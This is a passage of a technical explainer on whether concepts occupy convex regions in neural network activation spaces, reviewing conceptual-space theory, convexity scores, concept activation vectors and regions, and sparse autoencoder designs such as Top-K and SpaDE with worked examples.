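How often the hull conditions rule out a unit depends on the shapes of concepts in activation space. If a concept fills a convex region, no non-concept point can lie in the hull of its examples, so a large enough unit can separate those examples from any finite set of other points. If the region has a hole or consists of several pieces, a single input in the hole or between the pieces can make separation impossible for every unit.

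A dataset alone is rarely enough to show whether a concept is convex. In high dimensions, the convex hull of a concept's examples contains almost no other data points, so even examples from a very irregular region can pass the test. Researchers therefore have to examine the space between the examples.

### Natural concepts as convex regions

The idea that concepts are convex comes from cognitive science. Peter Gärdenfors represents meanings in conceptual spaces, where each object is a point and more similar objects are closer together. A space has one or more domains, such as colour, shape and taste. According to *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* (Gärdenfors, 2024), a natural property is a convex region of one domain, and a concept such as "dog" combines convex regions from several. This implies, for example, that no language has a single word for "green or orange", because green and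 orange are separate regions of colour space. Gärdenfors cites Gerhard Jäger's research on colour terms as strong support.

One argument for the thesis relies on prototypes, the most typical members of a category. People judge robins to be more typical birds than penguins, for instance. Suppose a mind assigns each object x to the category with the closest prototype. Then x is closer to prototype p than to prototype q when |x − p|² < |x − q|². The |x|² terms cancel, which leaves

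2(p − q)·x > |p|² − |q|²

This is a half-space. With k prototypes, each category is the intersection of k − 1 half-spaces, so it is convex and a unit of k − 1 neurons can represent it.

Gärdenfors also argues that convex categories are easy to learn. A learner can average a few examples to get a prototype, and the prototypes determine the boundaries. This could help explain how children learn nine or ten words a day. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (*Spaces in the Brain*, 2016) add that convexity makes communication effective. If two people share a colour space and both call two shades "red", convexity guarantees that they also agree on every shade in between.

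### The case against convexity

Hernández-Conde argues in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that none of these reasons requires convexity. Prototypes only require a region to be star-shaped, meaning it contains the whole segment from the prototype to each point in the region. If a penguin is a bird, anything between a penguin and the prototypical bird should be a bird too, but something between a penguin and an ostrich need not be.

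The argument from closest prototypes also depends on using Euclidean distance and weighting every category equally. Hernández-Conde suggests that people may favor categories they know well, for example by multiplying the distance to a prototype by 1 + 1/n after seeing n examples. Suppose someone has seen hundreds of dogs but only one fox, and the prototypes are at (0, 0) for dogs and (3, 0) for foxes. Distances to the fox prototype are then doubled, so the fox region is roughly a disc of radius 2 around (4, 0). Everything outside the disc counts as a dog, so the dog region has a hole. It isn't even star-shaped, because the line from (7, 0) to the dog prototype passes through the fox region.

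Other objections to convexity concern particular concepts. Apples can be red or green, but orange lies between red and green. Swans are black or white, and every path between the two in colour space passes through colours that swans don't have.

In a reply, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors accepts that prototypes require only star-shaped regions. But he proposes convexity as an empirical hypothesis, which would have no content if it were guaranteed to hold. He also knows of no psychological data that support the weighted distances. He denies that colour helps to define swans, since people would call a yellow bird a swan if it were like one in every other respect. This is plausible for swans, but the convexity thesis becomes hard to refute if its defenders can drop any domain in which a concept turns out not to be convex.

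The dispute about distance matters less for neural networks, because a neuron's boundary is flat regardless of which distance measure a researcher chooses. The gap between black and white swans is also a problem only if some other input falls into it.

### Two convexity scores

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, developed two scores to test Gärdenfors's idea in trained networks. Both use the class that the model predicts for each input, not the true class. The straight-line score for a class in a given layer takes four steps:

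1. Collect the layer's activations for inputs that the model assigns to the class.
2. Choose random pairs of these points and place ten evenly spaced points on the segment between each pair.
3. Feed these new points through the remaining layers and record the share that the model assigns to the same class.
4. Average the shares over all pairs.

The graph score uses only real data points:

1. Link every data point to its ten nearest neighbours.
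2. Choose random pairs of points from the class and find the shortest path along the links between them.
3. Record the share of intermediate points on the path that belong to the class. Directly linked pairs score 1, and pairs with no path between them score 0.
4. Average the shares over all pairs.

The graph score and the straight-line score can differ widely. If a class forms a ring, its graph score can be 1 because the shortest paths run around the ring, even though straight segments cross the hole. A class made of two distant clusters inside one half-space has a straight-line score of 1, but the graph may have no path between the clusters.

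Only the straight-line score relates directly to the hull conditions, and even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that they hold. Suppose a class has examples at the three corners of a triangle and its region has a small hole in the middle. Every segment between examples stays inside the region, so the score is 1, but an input in the hole would be outside the class and still lie in the examples' hull. A low score may come from points that no real input produces, and then a unit can still separate the data.

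### Results in five domains

Tětková and colleagues measured networks before and after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). The pretrained networks had not learned the classes, so they trained a linear classifier on the last layer and used its predictions. Random labels give a graph score of about 1 divided by the number of classes.

| Data | Classes | Graph score with random labels | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
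|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 46.8% | 83.6% |
| Wrist-sensor recordings of activity | 4 | 25% | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 10% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 5% | 60% | 68.9% |
| Images of blood cells | 8 | 12.5% | 85.3% | 93.5% |

All graph scores were well above these baselines, and fine-tuning generally raised both the graph and straight-line scores. In the pretrained activity network, the straight-line score rose from about 80 percent in the first layer measured to 100 percent in the last. The graph score was lower and stayed below 100 percent in the last layer, perhaps because some classes consisted of separate clusters.

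Random labels are a weak comparison, because classes will score as more convex than random labels if similar inputs cluster at all. A higher score can show that the classes are more convex than arbitrary sets of inputs, but not that they are nearly convex or that training made them so.

Tětková and colleagues also tested whether convexity makes a class easier to learn. They compared each class's convexity score in the pretrained network with its recall after fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the straight-line score. Correlations of this size account for only about 5 or 6 percent of the variation in recall, though they describe the association as strong. They pooled classes from all five domains despite warning that scores from different domains aren't directly comparable, so differences between domains may have affected the result.

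A later version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. The university's announcement, *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), repeats the main findings that convexity is common, fine-tuning increases it, and it helps to predict later performance. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) compared graph scores with how often image models agreed with people about which of three objects was the odd one out. It found a correlation in both pretrained and fine-tuned vision transformers. Since a ring can have a perfect graph score, this result doesn't show whether units can separate the classes.

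### Why the last layer is always convex

The straight-line score of 100 percent in the last layer follows from the way a classifier chooses its answer. Suppose the last layer produces the activation vector h, and the classifier gives class k the score aₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ. The softmax function turns the scores of K classes into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(aₖ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + … + exp(a_K))

All the probabilities have the same denominator, and the exponential function is increasing, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. The model therefore predicts class k exactly where, for every other class j,

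(wₖ − wⱼ)·h + (bₖ − bⱼ) > 0

Each of these conditions defines a half-space, unless the two classes have identical weights, in which case it holds everywhere or nowhere. The region for class k is the intersection of these sets, so it is convex. A unit of at most K − 1 neurons can reproduce the model's decisions about a class exactly. With the 1,000 classes of photographs, that is at most 999 neurons for each class.

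This proof works for any weights, including random ones, so convexity in the last layer isn't evidence that a network has learned anything. The proof also applies only to the classes the model predicts, not to the true classes. Suppose a model gives "cat" the score x and "dog" the score y, and predicts "cat" wherever x is greater than y. If there are cats at (3, 1) and (1, 3) and a dog at (1.5, 2.5), the model mistakes the second cat for a dog. Both predicted regions are half-planes, which are convex, but the dog lies on the segment between the two cats, so no unit can separate the true cats from it. The pretrained image network predicted the wrong class for more than half of the pictures.

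Training can make the true classes separable too. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which the final-layer representations of a classifier's categories converge to the corners of a simplex. A simplex generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron to any number of dimensions. Once each class clusters tightly around its own corner, one neuron can separate it from the rest. Misclassified examples may still lie near the wrong corner.

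In an earlier layer, the region for a class can have holes or several pieces, like the square ring in the network that solved the corner example. High straight-line scores in early layers are therefore an empirical finding about trained networks. Tětková and colleagues suggest that attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions, also promotes convexity because it uses softmax. But attention uses the softmax values to compute a weighted average of vectors, rather than to pick the highest value, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

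### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts in language models lie on curves, and a curve is convex only if it is straight. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such concepts by grouping sparse-autoencoder neurons whose output vectors point in similar directions, then plotting the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles in calendar order. Experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles to calculate with days and months.

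A half-space can easily separate one day of the week from the other six. Suppose the days lie at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1. A neuron whose weights point towards Monday gives Monday a score of 1 before the bias, and gives Sunday and Tuesday cos(51.4°), or 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday alone. One neuron can also pick out the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are adjacent. It can't pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday in this plane, because the segment from Monday to Wednesday crosses the segment from Tuesday to Thursday. A unit can pick out those three days, since no day lies in the convex hull of the others.

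For the concept "day of the week", the convex hull of the seven days is a polygon that fills most of the circle. An unrelated word may appear near its centre, and then no unit that reads only this plane can be active for all seven days but not for the word. But the word may differ from the days in a direction outside the plane. If the days are at (cos θ, sin θ, 1) and the word is at (0, 0, 0), a neuron that is active when the third coordinate exceeds 0.5 separates them. A plot of the circle's plane therefore can't show whether the concept is separable in the full space.

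In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether activations between those for neighbouring days of the week represent anything in a model. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved an activation around it in equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. In a late layer, the output changed more smoothly, perhaps because late layers mainly represent the model's next prediction.

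The arcs between days also didn't represent the time of day. Mentioning a clock time shifted the average angle by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but a move of the same size off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Days mentioned in ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, not a continuous ring.

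They also found that uncertainty about the day mainly moves an activation along the line between the centre of the ring and a day, instead of around the ring. This can change how many neurons are needed to separate a day from the others. Suppose a confident Monday is at (1, 0) and an uncertain one is at (0.5, 0). The midpoint between Sunday and Tuesday is (0.62, 0), which lies between the two Mondays, so no single neuron can separate both Mondays from Sunday and Tuesday. Two neurons can, if their boundaries pass through the centre and run halfway between Monday and each of those days.

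### Polytopes and curved surfaces

Categories such as "animal" may have a simpler shape. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarizes research by Park and colleagues in which a category corresponds to the convex polytope spanned by the vectors of its members, usually a simplex. Any finite set of vectors spans a convex polytope, so this shape would be convex whatever the model had learned, and a non-member could still lie inside it. Finding a simplex is more informative, because one neuron can separate any subset of its corners from the rest. For instance, if a category has three members at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the neuron max(0, x + y − 0.5) is active for the first two and outputs zero for the third.

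Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements of temperatures, ages, years and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. They call these arrangements manifolds, a mathematical term for smooth curves and surfaces, but say it is an open question whether they meet the strict definition. When they moved activations from one value towards another, the model's output changed smoothly. The experiments on weekdays suggest that this smoothness can depend on the layer and doesn't prove that activations from ordinary inputs occupy the space in between.

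Curvature can make concepts easier to separate. If temperatures lay on a straight line, picking out the range from 20 to 30 degrees would take two neurons, one for each end. If temperature t is instead at the point (t, t²) on a parabola, one neuron is enough, with the score

(t − 20)(30 − t) = 50t − t² − 600

This is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant, and it is positive only between 20 and 30.

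A half-space can also cut off a patch of a curved surface, even though the surface isn't convex. Bhalla and colleagues describe the colours as lying along a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface. If each colour is at (x, y, x² + y²), one neuron can pick out all colours whose first two coordinates lie within any chosen circle.

Most of the trained autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues studied had neurons that responded to the last digit of a year and so became active every ten years. If the years lay on a straight line, any half-space that included 1987 and 1997 would also include 1990. A ReLU neuron that is active for 1987 and 1997 but not for 1990 is therefore evidence that the years don't lie on a line. Other neurons responded to limited stretches of a curve, and some explanation methods are designed for such local or curved regions.

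A curved concept violates the hull condition for units only if other inputs fall inside its hull. If another input lay between colours on opposite sides of the bowl of colours, no unit could include all the colours and exclude that input. Approximation is harder because any unit that covers the whole surface also covers the inside of the bowl, so its error is at least the weight assigned to that space.

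## Choosing an explanation method whose regions fit the concept

Each explanation method can describe only concepts whose regions have certain shapes. A concept vector marks off a half-space, for example, while other methods use pyramids, neighbourhoods of prototypes or Gaussian clouds. If a concept's region has a different shape, the method may miss the concept even though the network represents it. More flexible regions fit more concepts, but they also fit arbitrary sets of examples more easily, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the network represents the concept.

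### Labels and formulas for one neuron

Network dissection (2017) searches for a human label that matches a neuron's strongest activations. Its high threshold shifts the neuron's boundary without rotating it, so the region is still a half-space in the space of the neuron's inputs. The method can therefore find an exact match only for concepts that pass the test for a single neuron. When a label fits poorly, the intersection over union between the label and the neuron's activity is low.

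Compositional explanations, from 2020, keep the same region but describe it with a logical formula. In the corner example, suppose the four corners are dogs and the outer points are a car, a tree, a boat and a lamp. The neuron max(0, x + y + 2.5) is active for the dogs, the car and the tree. Its intersection over union is 4/6 with the label "dog" and 1 with the formula "dog or car or tree". Although the formula fits perfectly, the neuron's being active still doesn't distinguish dogs from cars. A formula that joins unrelated things with "or" suggests that the neuron represents none of them by itself. Allowing longer formulas can only raise the best score, so scores are comparable only at the same maximum length.

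Researchers were still improving both methods in 2025, although the formulas that La Rosa and Gilpin found fitted their neurons poorly.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues start from the concept instead. Their concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to a boundary between the concept's examples and contrast examples. To test whether a class depends on the concept, they move the activation of each input in the class slightly along this vector. The TCAV score is the share of these inputs for which the model's score for the class rises.

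The vector depends heavily on the contrast examples. If the only contrast example for the corner concept is (3, 0), the boundary with the widest margin is x = 2 and the vector points left. If the only contrast example is (0, 3), the vector points down. The two vectors are perpendicular, although both are named after the same concept. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice of contrast examples can substantially change a vector's meaning in a skin-cancer classifier. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) builds each vector between two named concepts, such as the digits 0 and 6, so the contrast is explicit. Such a vector describes how the two concepts differ, but it may not separate either one from anything else.

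Nicolson and colleagues report that the classifiers behind concept vectors typically reach 80 to 95 percent accuracy, so the half-space is usually only an approximate fit. They also identify three properties that can make TCAV scores misleading, and recommend a check for each:

- **Inconsistency across layers.** Vectors for the same concept in two layers generally don't have the same effect on the model. Suppose one layer passes the number a to the next as max(0, a). Adding 1 to a raises the output by 1 when a is 2 but by nothing when a is −2, so no fixed addition in the second layer matches it. They recommend computing vectors in several layers.
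- **Entanglement.** A vector for "striped" may also point towards "red", and the TCAV score then mixes the effects of both. They recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts and checking whether the similarities make sense.
- **Dependence on position.** A vector may represent stripes on the left of a picture instead of stripes in general. They recommend visualizing where in the picture the vector responds. Researchers can also build separate vectors for left and right on purpose, to test whether a model treats the two positions alike.

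These checks concern what a half-space means. They can't help when the concept doesn't fit in one.

### Regions for scattered clusters

A network can separate every class it was trained on without making a concept shared by several classes linearly separable. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras, and the concept "stripes". Tigers could be at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), with each class's score equal to the dot product of the activation and the class's own point. Tigers then score 2 for "tiger", 0 for "lion" and "cow", and −2 for "zebra", and the other three classes work the same way, so the classifier is perfect. But the striped animals lie on one diagonal and the unstriped animals on the other, as in exclusive-or, so no concept vector can separate them.

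Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with one based on closeness to examples. They measure closeness with a kernel, a function of two points that shrinks as the points move apart. The concept density at a point h is

ρ(h) = average kernel value with concept examples − average kernel value with contrast examples

The concept activation region contains roughly the points where this density is positive. In practice, the region comes from fitting a support vector classifier that uses the same kernel but needs only some of the examples.

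With the kernel exp(−|h − h′|²), this density solves the corner example even when the origin is a non-concept point, which no unit can do. It is about 0.23 at each corner, −0.06 at the origin and −0.20 at the outer points. But a narrow enough kernel can fit any labels by putting a separate small region around each example, so only accuracy on new examples is evidence that the density fits the concept.

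In networks that classify digits, heartbeats and birds, the kernel regions were substantially more accurate than linear classifiers on held-out examples, especially in deep layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the larger gap in deep layers to their smaller number of dimensions, which makes linear separation harder. Having fewer dimensions explains why a linear classifier may fail to fit its training examples, but high dimension alone wouldn't make it accurate on new ones.

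They also define a TCAR score, which is the share of a class's examples that lie in the concept's region. They compared both scores with the share of each class that people had labeled as having the concept:

| Data | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR by design. TCAR estimates how often a class has the concept, whereas TCAV measures whether the class's score responds to a small step in the concept's direction. TCAR would be high for a network that places every crow in the region for "black wings", even if the network doesn't use wing colour to predict the species.

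A kernel isn't always necessary. In a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, Crabbé and van der Schaar used flat boundaries to look for the five grades doctors assign to tumours, and held-out accuracy was between 90 and 100 percent. Two scores among the network's inputs determine the grade, so the information was available from the start.

The choice of kernel also limits which changes of coordinates leave the region unchanged. A radial kernel depends only on distance, so it gives the same region after a rotation or shift. Stretching one coordinate can change the region, though it never changes whether a neuron can separate two sets.

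### The regions behind each sparse autoencoder

The design of a sparse autoencoder limits the regions its neurons can have, even though it doesn't start from a chosen concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these limits by treating the activation function as a projection, which replaces the list of scores with the nearest list in some allowed set. For ReLU, the allowed set contains all lists without negative numbers, and Top-K also requires that at most k numbers be above zero. JumpReLU, which passes a score unchanged above a threshold and outputs zero below it, combines a shifted ReLU with a step.

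A ReLU or JumpReLU neuron is active when its own score exceeds a threshold, so its region is a half-space. A Top-K neuron is active only when its score is among the K highest. In the version that Hindupur and colleagues analyse, the scores have no separate biases, so doubling an input's distance from a common centre doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Each region is therefore a union of infinite pyramids with a shared tip. Such a neuron can separate concepts by direction from the centre but not by distance. If a network represented "warm" and "hot" as a shorter and a longer vector in the same direction, the same Top-K neurons would be active for both.

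Top-K also allows the same number of active neurons for every input. This suits concepts whose examples all vary in about the same number of ways, but a complicated concept may need more neurons than a simple one.

### How competition removes activations

With separate biases, competition can produce shapes that no unit of ReLU neurons can. Zhang and colleagues call this effect rank interference. A neuron with a positive score still outputs zero if at least k others score higher. In their example, k is 2 and three neurons have scores 1, x + 2 and 2 − x. When x is between −1 and 1, both other neurons score higher than the first, so the first is active on either side of this interval but not inside it.

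The same idea solves the corner example with the origin included. Let k be 2 again, and let five neurons have these scores:

z₀ = 1, z₁ = x + 1.5, z₂ = 1.5 − x, z₃ = x − 1, z₄ = −x − 1

At the corners, only one other neuron has a higher value than z₀, so the first neuron is active. At (0, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), z₁ and z₂ are both 1.5 and switch it off. At (3, 0), z₁ and z₃ switch it off, and at (−3, 0), z₂ and z₄ do. The neuron's region is two vertical strips, one on each side of the origin, and it separates the concept perfectly.

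Zhang and colleagues give an exact formula for what competition does to the error. Let P be the region where the unit's scores are all positive, Q the part where its neurons are really active, and I the part that competition removes. For a concept C and weighting μ,

μ(C Δ Q) = μ(C Δ P) + μ(C ∩ I) − μ((P \ C) ∩ I)

Competition adds an error for every concept point it removes and corrects one for every non-concept point it removes. In the example, the score z₀ is positive everywhere, so P wrongly includes five of the nine points. Competition removes exactly these five, so the error falls from 5/9 to 0.

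The first neuron's weights are all zero here, so inspecting them would reveal nothing about the concept. The other neurons supply every boundary. This matters for trained autoencoders too, because a single Top-K neuron gave the highest F1 across both architectures for 12 of the 15 concepts that Zhang and colleagues tested (ten picture classes and five star ratings). A label for such a neuron holds only while the neurons it competes with stay the same.

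### Distances to prototypes

Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE for concepts that a half-space can't separate and that differ in how many dimensions they have. Each neuron has a prototype pᵢ, a point in activation space, and its score for an activation x is −λ|x − pᵢ|², where λ is a learned positive number. A function called sparsemax then replaces the list of scores with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Usually only a few neurons, those with prototypes near x, get a number above zero, and how many do can vary between inputs.

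From the definition of sparsemax, neuron i is active exactly when

Σⱼ max(0, λ(|x − pᵢ|² − |x − pⱼ|²)) < 1

For example, if the prototypes are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and λ = 2, the middle neuron is active between 0.25 and 1.75. It therefore separates a cluster around 1 from clusters around 0 and 2, which no single ReLU neuron can do.

The formula for a SpaDE neuron implies that its whole region is convex, which is a stronger claim than Hindupur and colleagues' description of the region as a union of convex polytopes near the neuron's prototype. The |x|² terms cancel in each difference, so every term of the sum is the larger of zero and a linear function plus a constant. At a point between two others, such a sum is at most the corresponding weighted average of its values at those two points, so if it is below 1 at both, it is below 1 everywhere between them. One SpaDE neuron can thus replace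 a unit of ReLU neurons, but like such a unit, it can't separate the corner concept from the origin or represent a concept with a hole.

### Testing the encoders

To test these predictions, Hindupur and colleagues trained all four kinds of autoencoder on six clusters in the plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin at alternating distances of 1 and 3. A flat boundary can separate each outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one, because each inner centre is a weighted average of the three outer centres. For the inner centre (1, 0), the weights are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9.

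The best ReLU and JumpReLU neurons reached an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for an inner one. SpaDE's best neurons reached 1 for both. Top-K did somewhat poorly on both, although directions from the origin distinguish all six clusters. It instead reconstructed the data using just two neurons as perpendicular axes. All four kinds reached similar reconstruction errors when many neurons could be active, so the errors couldn't be used to tell which kinds had neurons that matched the clusters.

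Geometry only partly explains the F1 limit of 0.5. A neuron that covers an inner cluster and two others of equal size has an F1 of 0.5. A half-space whose weights point 30 degrees away from the inner cluster can cover that cluster and only one other, which gives an F1 of about 0.67, but training didn't produce one. Two such half-spaces, one on either side, share only the inner cluster, so a unit of two ReLU neurons could separate it almost perfectly. The experiment shows only that single ReLU neurons fail on this concept, so a ReLU autoencoder may still be able to represent it.

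A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. Top-K used the same number of neurons, k, for every cluster, and its error fell below 20 percent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other three encoders used more neurons for higher-dimensional clusters. With one choice of settings, the number of active SpaDE neurons nearly equalled each cluster's dimension.

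Hindupur and colleagues then trained autoencoders with 200 neurons each on vectors from DINOv2, an image model that turns each picture into 261 vectors. The pictures came from ten classes. SpaDE's best neurons had the highest F1 for every class, and reached 1 for some, including tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump. ReLU and JumpReLU scores varied between classes, which suggests that some classes are closer to linearly separable than others. Autoencoders normally have far more than 200 neurons, and these ten classes differ greatly, so the results may not carry over to larger autoencoders with finer concepts.

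Hindupur and colleagues don't claim SpaDE is the best encoder for every purpose. It assumes that Euclidean distance separates concepts, and if training pushes too hard to keep few neurons active, each neuron may cover only a special case. They also studied only mutually exclusive concepts, such as image classes. A text can be about cats, in French and angry at once, and its activation may not lie near a prototype for any of the three.

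### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide a language model's activation space into Gaussian clouds. They use a statistical model called a mixture of factor analyzers, which describes an activation in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions in which its points vary most, and z contains a point's coordinates along those directions. The model calculates the probability that each activation came from each region.

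The boundaries between the clouds can curve because the clouds can have different shapes. Suppose two equally common clouds on a line have the same centre, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The narrow cloud is more probable within 1.57 of the centre, and the wide one is more probable everywhere else. The wide cloud's region therefore has a hole in the middle, and neither a ReLU unit nor a SpaDE neuron can reproduce such a region.

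Shafran and colleagues trained such models on 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000 to 32,000 regions each. Some regions covered a single word, such as "in", and others covered a broad theme, such as films. A concept like emotion spanned several neighbouring regions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61 percent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 percent shared one with all three. A researcher who wants the whole concept must therefore decide which regions to join.

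They also tested whether interventions on the regions change what the model does. The benchmark asks a method to isolate a variable, such as the continent a city is in, and change the model's answer by changing only that variable. These are the accuracies for Gemma:

| Variable | Sparse autoencoder | Gaussian regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
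| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Position of a multiple-choice answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |

DAS learns directions for each variable from labeled examples. For the first three variables, using only the regions' centres worked about as well as using everything. For the multiple-choice variable, using only the centres reduced accuracy from 80 to 39 percent, so this variable depends on differences within regions.

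In a separate test, Shafran and colleagues steered the models' text towards a concept by moving activations towards a region's centre. This worked better than adding an autoencoder direction in most settings and roughly doubled the median score on Gemma. But a written instruction to discuss the concept and a supervised steering method both worked better still.

They also found that interpretable parts made up 96 percent of the regions' contribution to an activation, compared with 29 percent for sparse autoencoders. This gap is hard to interpret because the two methods were evaluated differently. The region method splits an activation into only two parts, and people judged one of those parts by comparing nearby examples, whereas for the autoencoders a language model checked whether an existing description of each active neuron fitted the context.

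The method works better for concepts that exclude each other than for concepts that combine freely. If any three of 1,000 independent features can occur together, there are about 166 million combinations, far too many to give each its own region. The ten directions within a region can represent some of this variation, but an autoencoder can represent each combination by activating three neurons.

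### Concept cones

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, ask which concept directions an autoencoder's vectors can form when summed with non-negative weights. The set of all such sums is a concept cone. As a reference, they use concept bottleneck models, which are trained to predict human-labeled concepts and then the final answer from those concepts. For each labeled concept, they look for a few autoencoder vectors whose weighted sum is close to the concept's direction. Coverage is the share of the directions' total squared length that these sums recover.

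Zhang and colleagues point out that the cone contains the vectors that can be built by combining an autoencoder's output vectors, while the encoder determines each neuron's activation region, the set of inputs that activate it. A concept's direction can therefore lie in the cone even if no neuron or unit separates the concept's examples from other inputs.

High coverage can also mean very little. In the plane, non-negative sums of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) reach every point, so these three vectors cover any concept direction. Rocchi and colleagues found this problem in practice when they compared trained Top-K autoencoders with random ones. For the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures, coverage was 0.17 for the trained autoencoder and 0.87 for the random one. R², which measures how well the autoencoder's activations predict the labeled concepts' activations, was 0.71 for the trained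 one and 0.32 for the random one.

They therefore recommend combining coverage with measures of whether the directions and activations agree, and they treat the labeled concepts as a partial reference rather than ground truth. Even for the trained autoencoders in this comparison, the F1 between the 20 most active concepts on each side was at most 0.17. So an autoencoder can carry much of the information about human concepts without having neurons that match them.

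### From suspected shape to method

We rarely know a concept's shape in advance, though the convexity measurements on trained networks give some hints. It takes the least work to start with a flat boundary and move to a more flexible region only when the flat one fails on held-out examples. The description of each shape below includes a sign that the method doesn't fit.

| Suspected shape of the concept | Suitable method | Sign of a misfit |
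|---|---|---|
| One side of a flat boundary | Concept activation vector, or one ReLU or JumpReLU neuron | Low held-out accuracy, or a vector that turns when the contrast examples change |
| Convex region surrounded by other concepts | Unit of several ReLU neurons, or one SpaDE neuron | A non-concept example in the concept's convex hull |
| Range of directions from a common centre | Top-K neuron | Concept and non-concept examples in the same direction at different distances |
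| Several clusters, or a region with a hole | Concept activation region with a radial kernel | Good fit to the training examples but not to new ones |
| Broad theme with finer distinctions inside it | Several neighbouring Gaussian regions with their local directions | Neighbouring regions with unrelated themes |
| Many independent concepts present at once | ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder | Neurons that are active for unrelated concepts |
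| Direction built from several simpler ones | Concept cone, with activation measures | A random dictionary that scores as well |

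## Finding and judging units in a trained sparse autoencoder

A trained sparse autoencoder may have no suitable unit for a concept even when the separation theorems show that one could exist. Trying every group of neurons is rarely possible, because even a small autoencoder with 4,096 neurons has about 11 billion groups of three.

### Ranking neurons by F1

Zhang and colleagues therefore use the same quick search they used for their artificial clusters. It ranks neurons by F1 and combines the best N into a unit. On real data, they try N from 1 to 20 and plot the unit's F1 against N.

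Each added neuron can only shrink the unit's activation region. Precision rises if the neuron mostly removes non-concept points, but recall falls if it also removes concept points. Suppose a concept has 100 of the 1,000 examples in a dataset, and the neurons make their errors independently:

| Each neuron is active on | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the concept, none of the rest | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
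| 90% of the concept, 20% of the rest | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| All of the concept, 50% of the rest | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Zhang and colleagues' curves had these three shapes too, and the shape depended mainly on L₀, the average number of neurons active on an input. Curves usually fell when L₀ was low, rose and then fell at intermediate values, and rose slowly when L₀ was high.

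The curve can fall even when the autoencoder has the concept, because its neurons may each cover a different part of it. Combining them with "or" then works better than combining them with "and". In the first row of the table, counting an input as detected when either of two neurons is active would raise F1 from 0.75 to 0.91.

### Photographs and reviews

Zhang and colleagues ran the search on ten classes of photographs and on Yelp sentences rated from one to five stars. In one ReLU autoencoder, the best single neuron for tench (a fish) had an F1 of 0.446, and the best five together reached 0.768. For one-star sentences, using three neurons instead of one raised F1 only from 0.541 to 0.590. Across all the ReLU autoencoders, several neurons together gave the best score for 13 of the 15 concepts, but a single Top-K neuron scored even higher for 12 of the 15.

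The best number of neurons increased with L₀, with average rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.82. At similar L₀, the best number tended to be lower for larger ReLU autoencoders, with correlations averaging −0.68 for photographs and −0.40 for reviews. The result for reviews is weak evidence because the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.70.

Zhang and colleagues chose N using the test scores and describe no separate validation set. The highest of the 20 test scores can't be lower than the single-neuron score, so this procedure can never show that combining neurons lowered F1. The large gain for tench is unlikely to result from this choice alone. The small gain for one-star sentences is less certain, and so is the count of 13 out of 15, since only one of the 20 sizes is a single neuron. Choosing N on one part of the data and calculating F1 on another would remove the problem.

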